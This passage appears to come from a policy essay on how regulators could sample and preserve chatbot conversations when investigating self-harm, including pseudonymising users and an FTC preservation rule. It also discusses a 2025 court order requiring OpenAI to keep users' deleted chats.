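A regulator investigating self-harm would also need to choose its sample carefully. If one conversation in 2,000 involved suicidal thoughts, a random sample of 20 million conversations would include about 10,000 of these, enough to estimate how often the chatbot referred people to help. But unless the company linked each user's conversations, the regulator could not see how someone became dependent on the chatbot over several months. The company could instead sample users rather than conversations, and replace each user's name with a code. Because linked conversations are easier to trace to a person, investigators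 should read them only on a secure system.

A company under investigation has to preserve relevant material, but under the FTC's rules that duty can lapse if staff do not write to the company for 12 months. From May to September 2025, a judge in the copyright case required OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted, and the company objected that this conflicted with its privacy promises. In a self-harm investigation, keeping only the conversations that a company's safety software had flagged would be less intrusive, but the company should also keep a small random sample of the others to show what the software missed.
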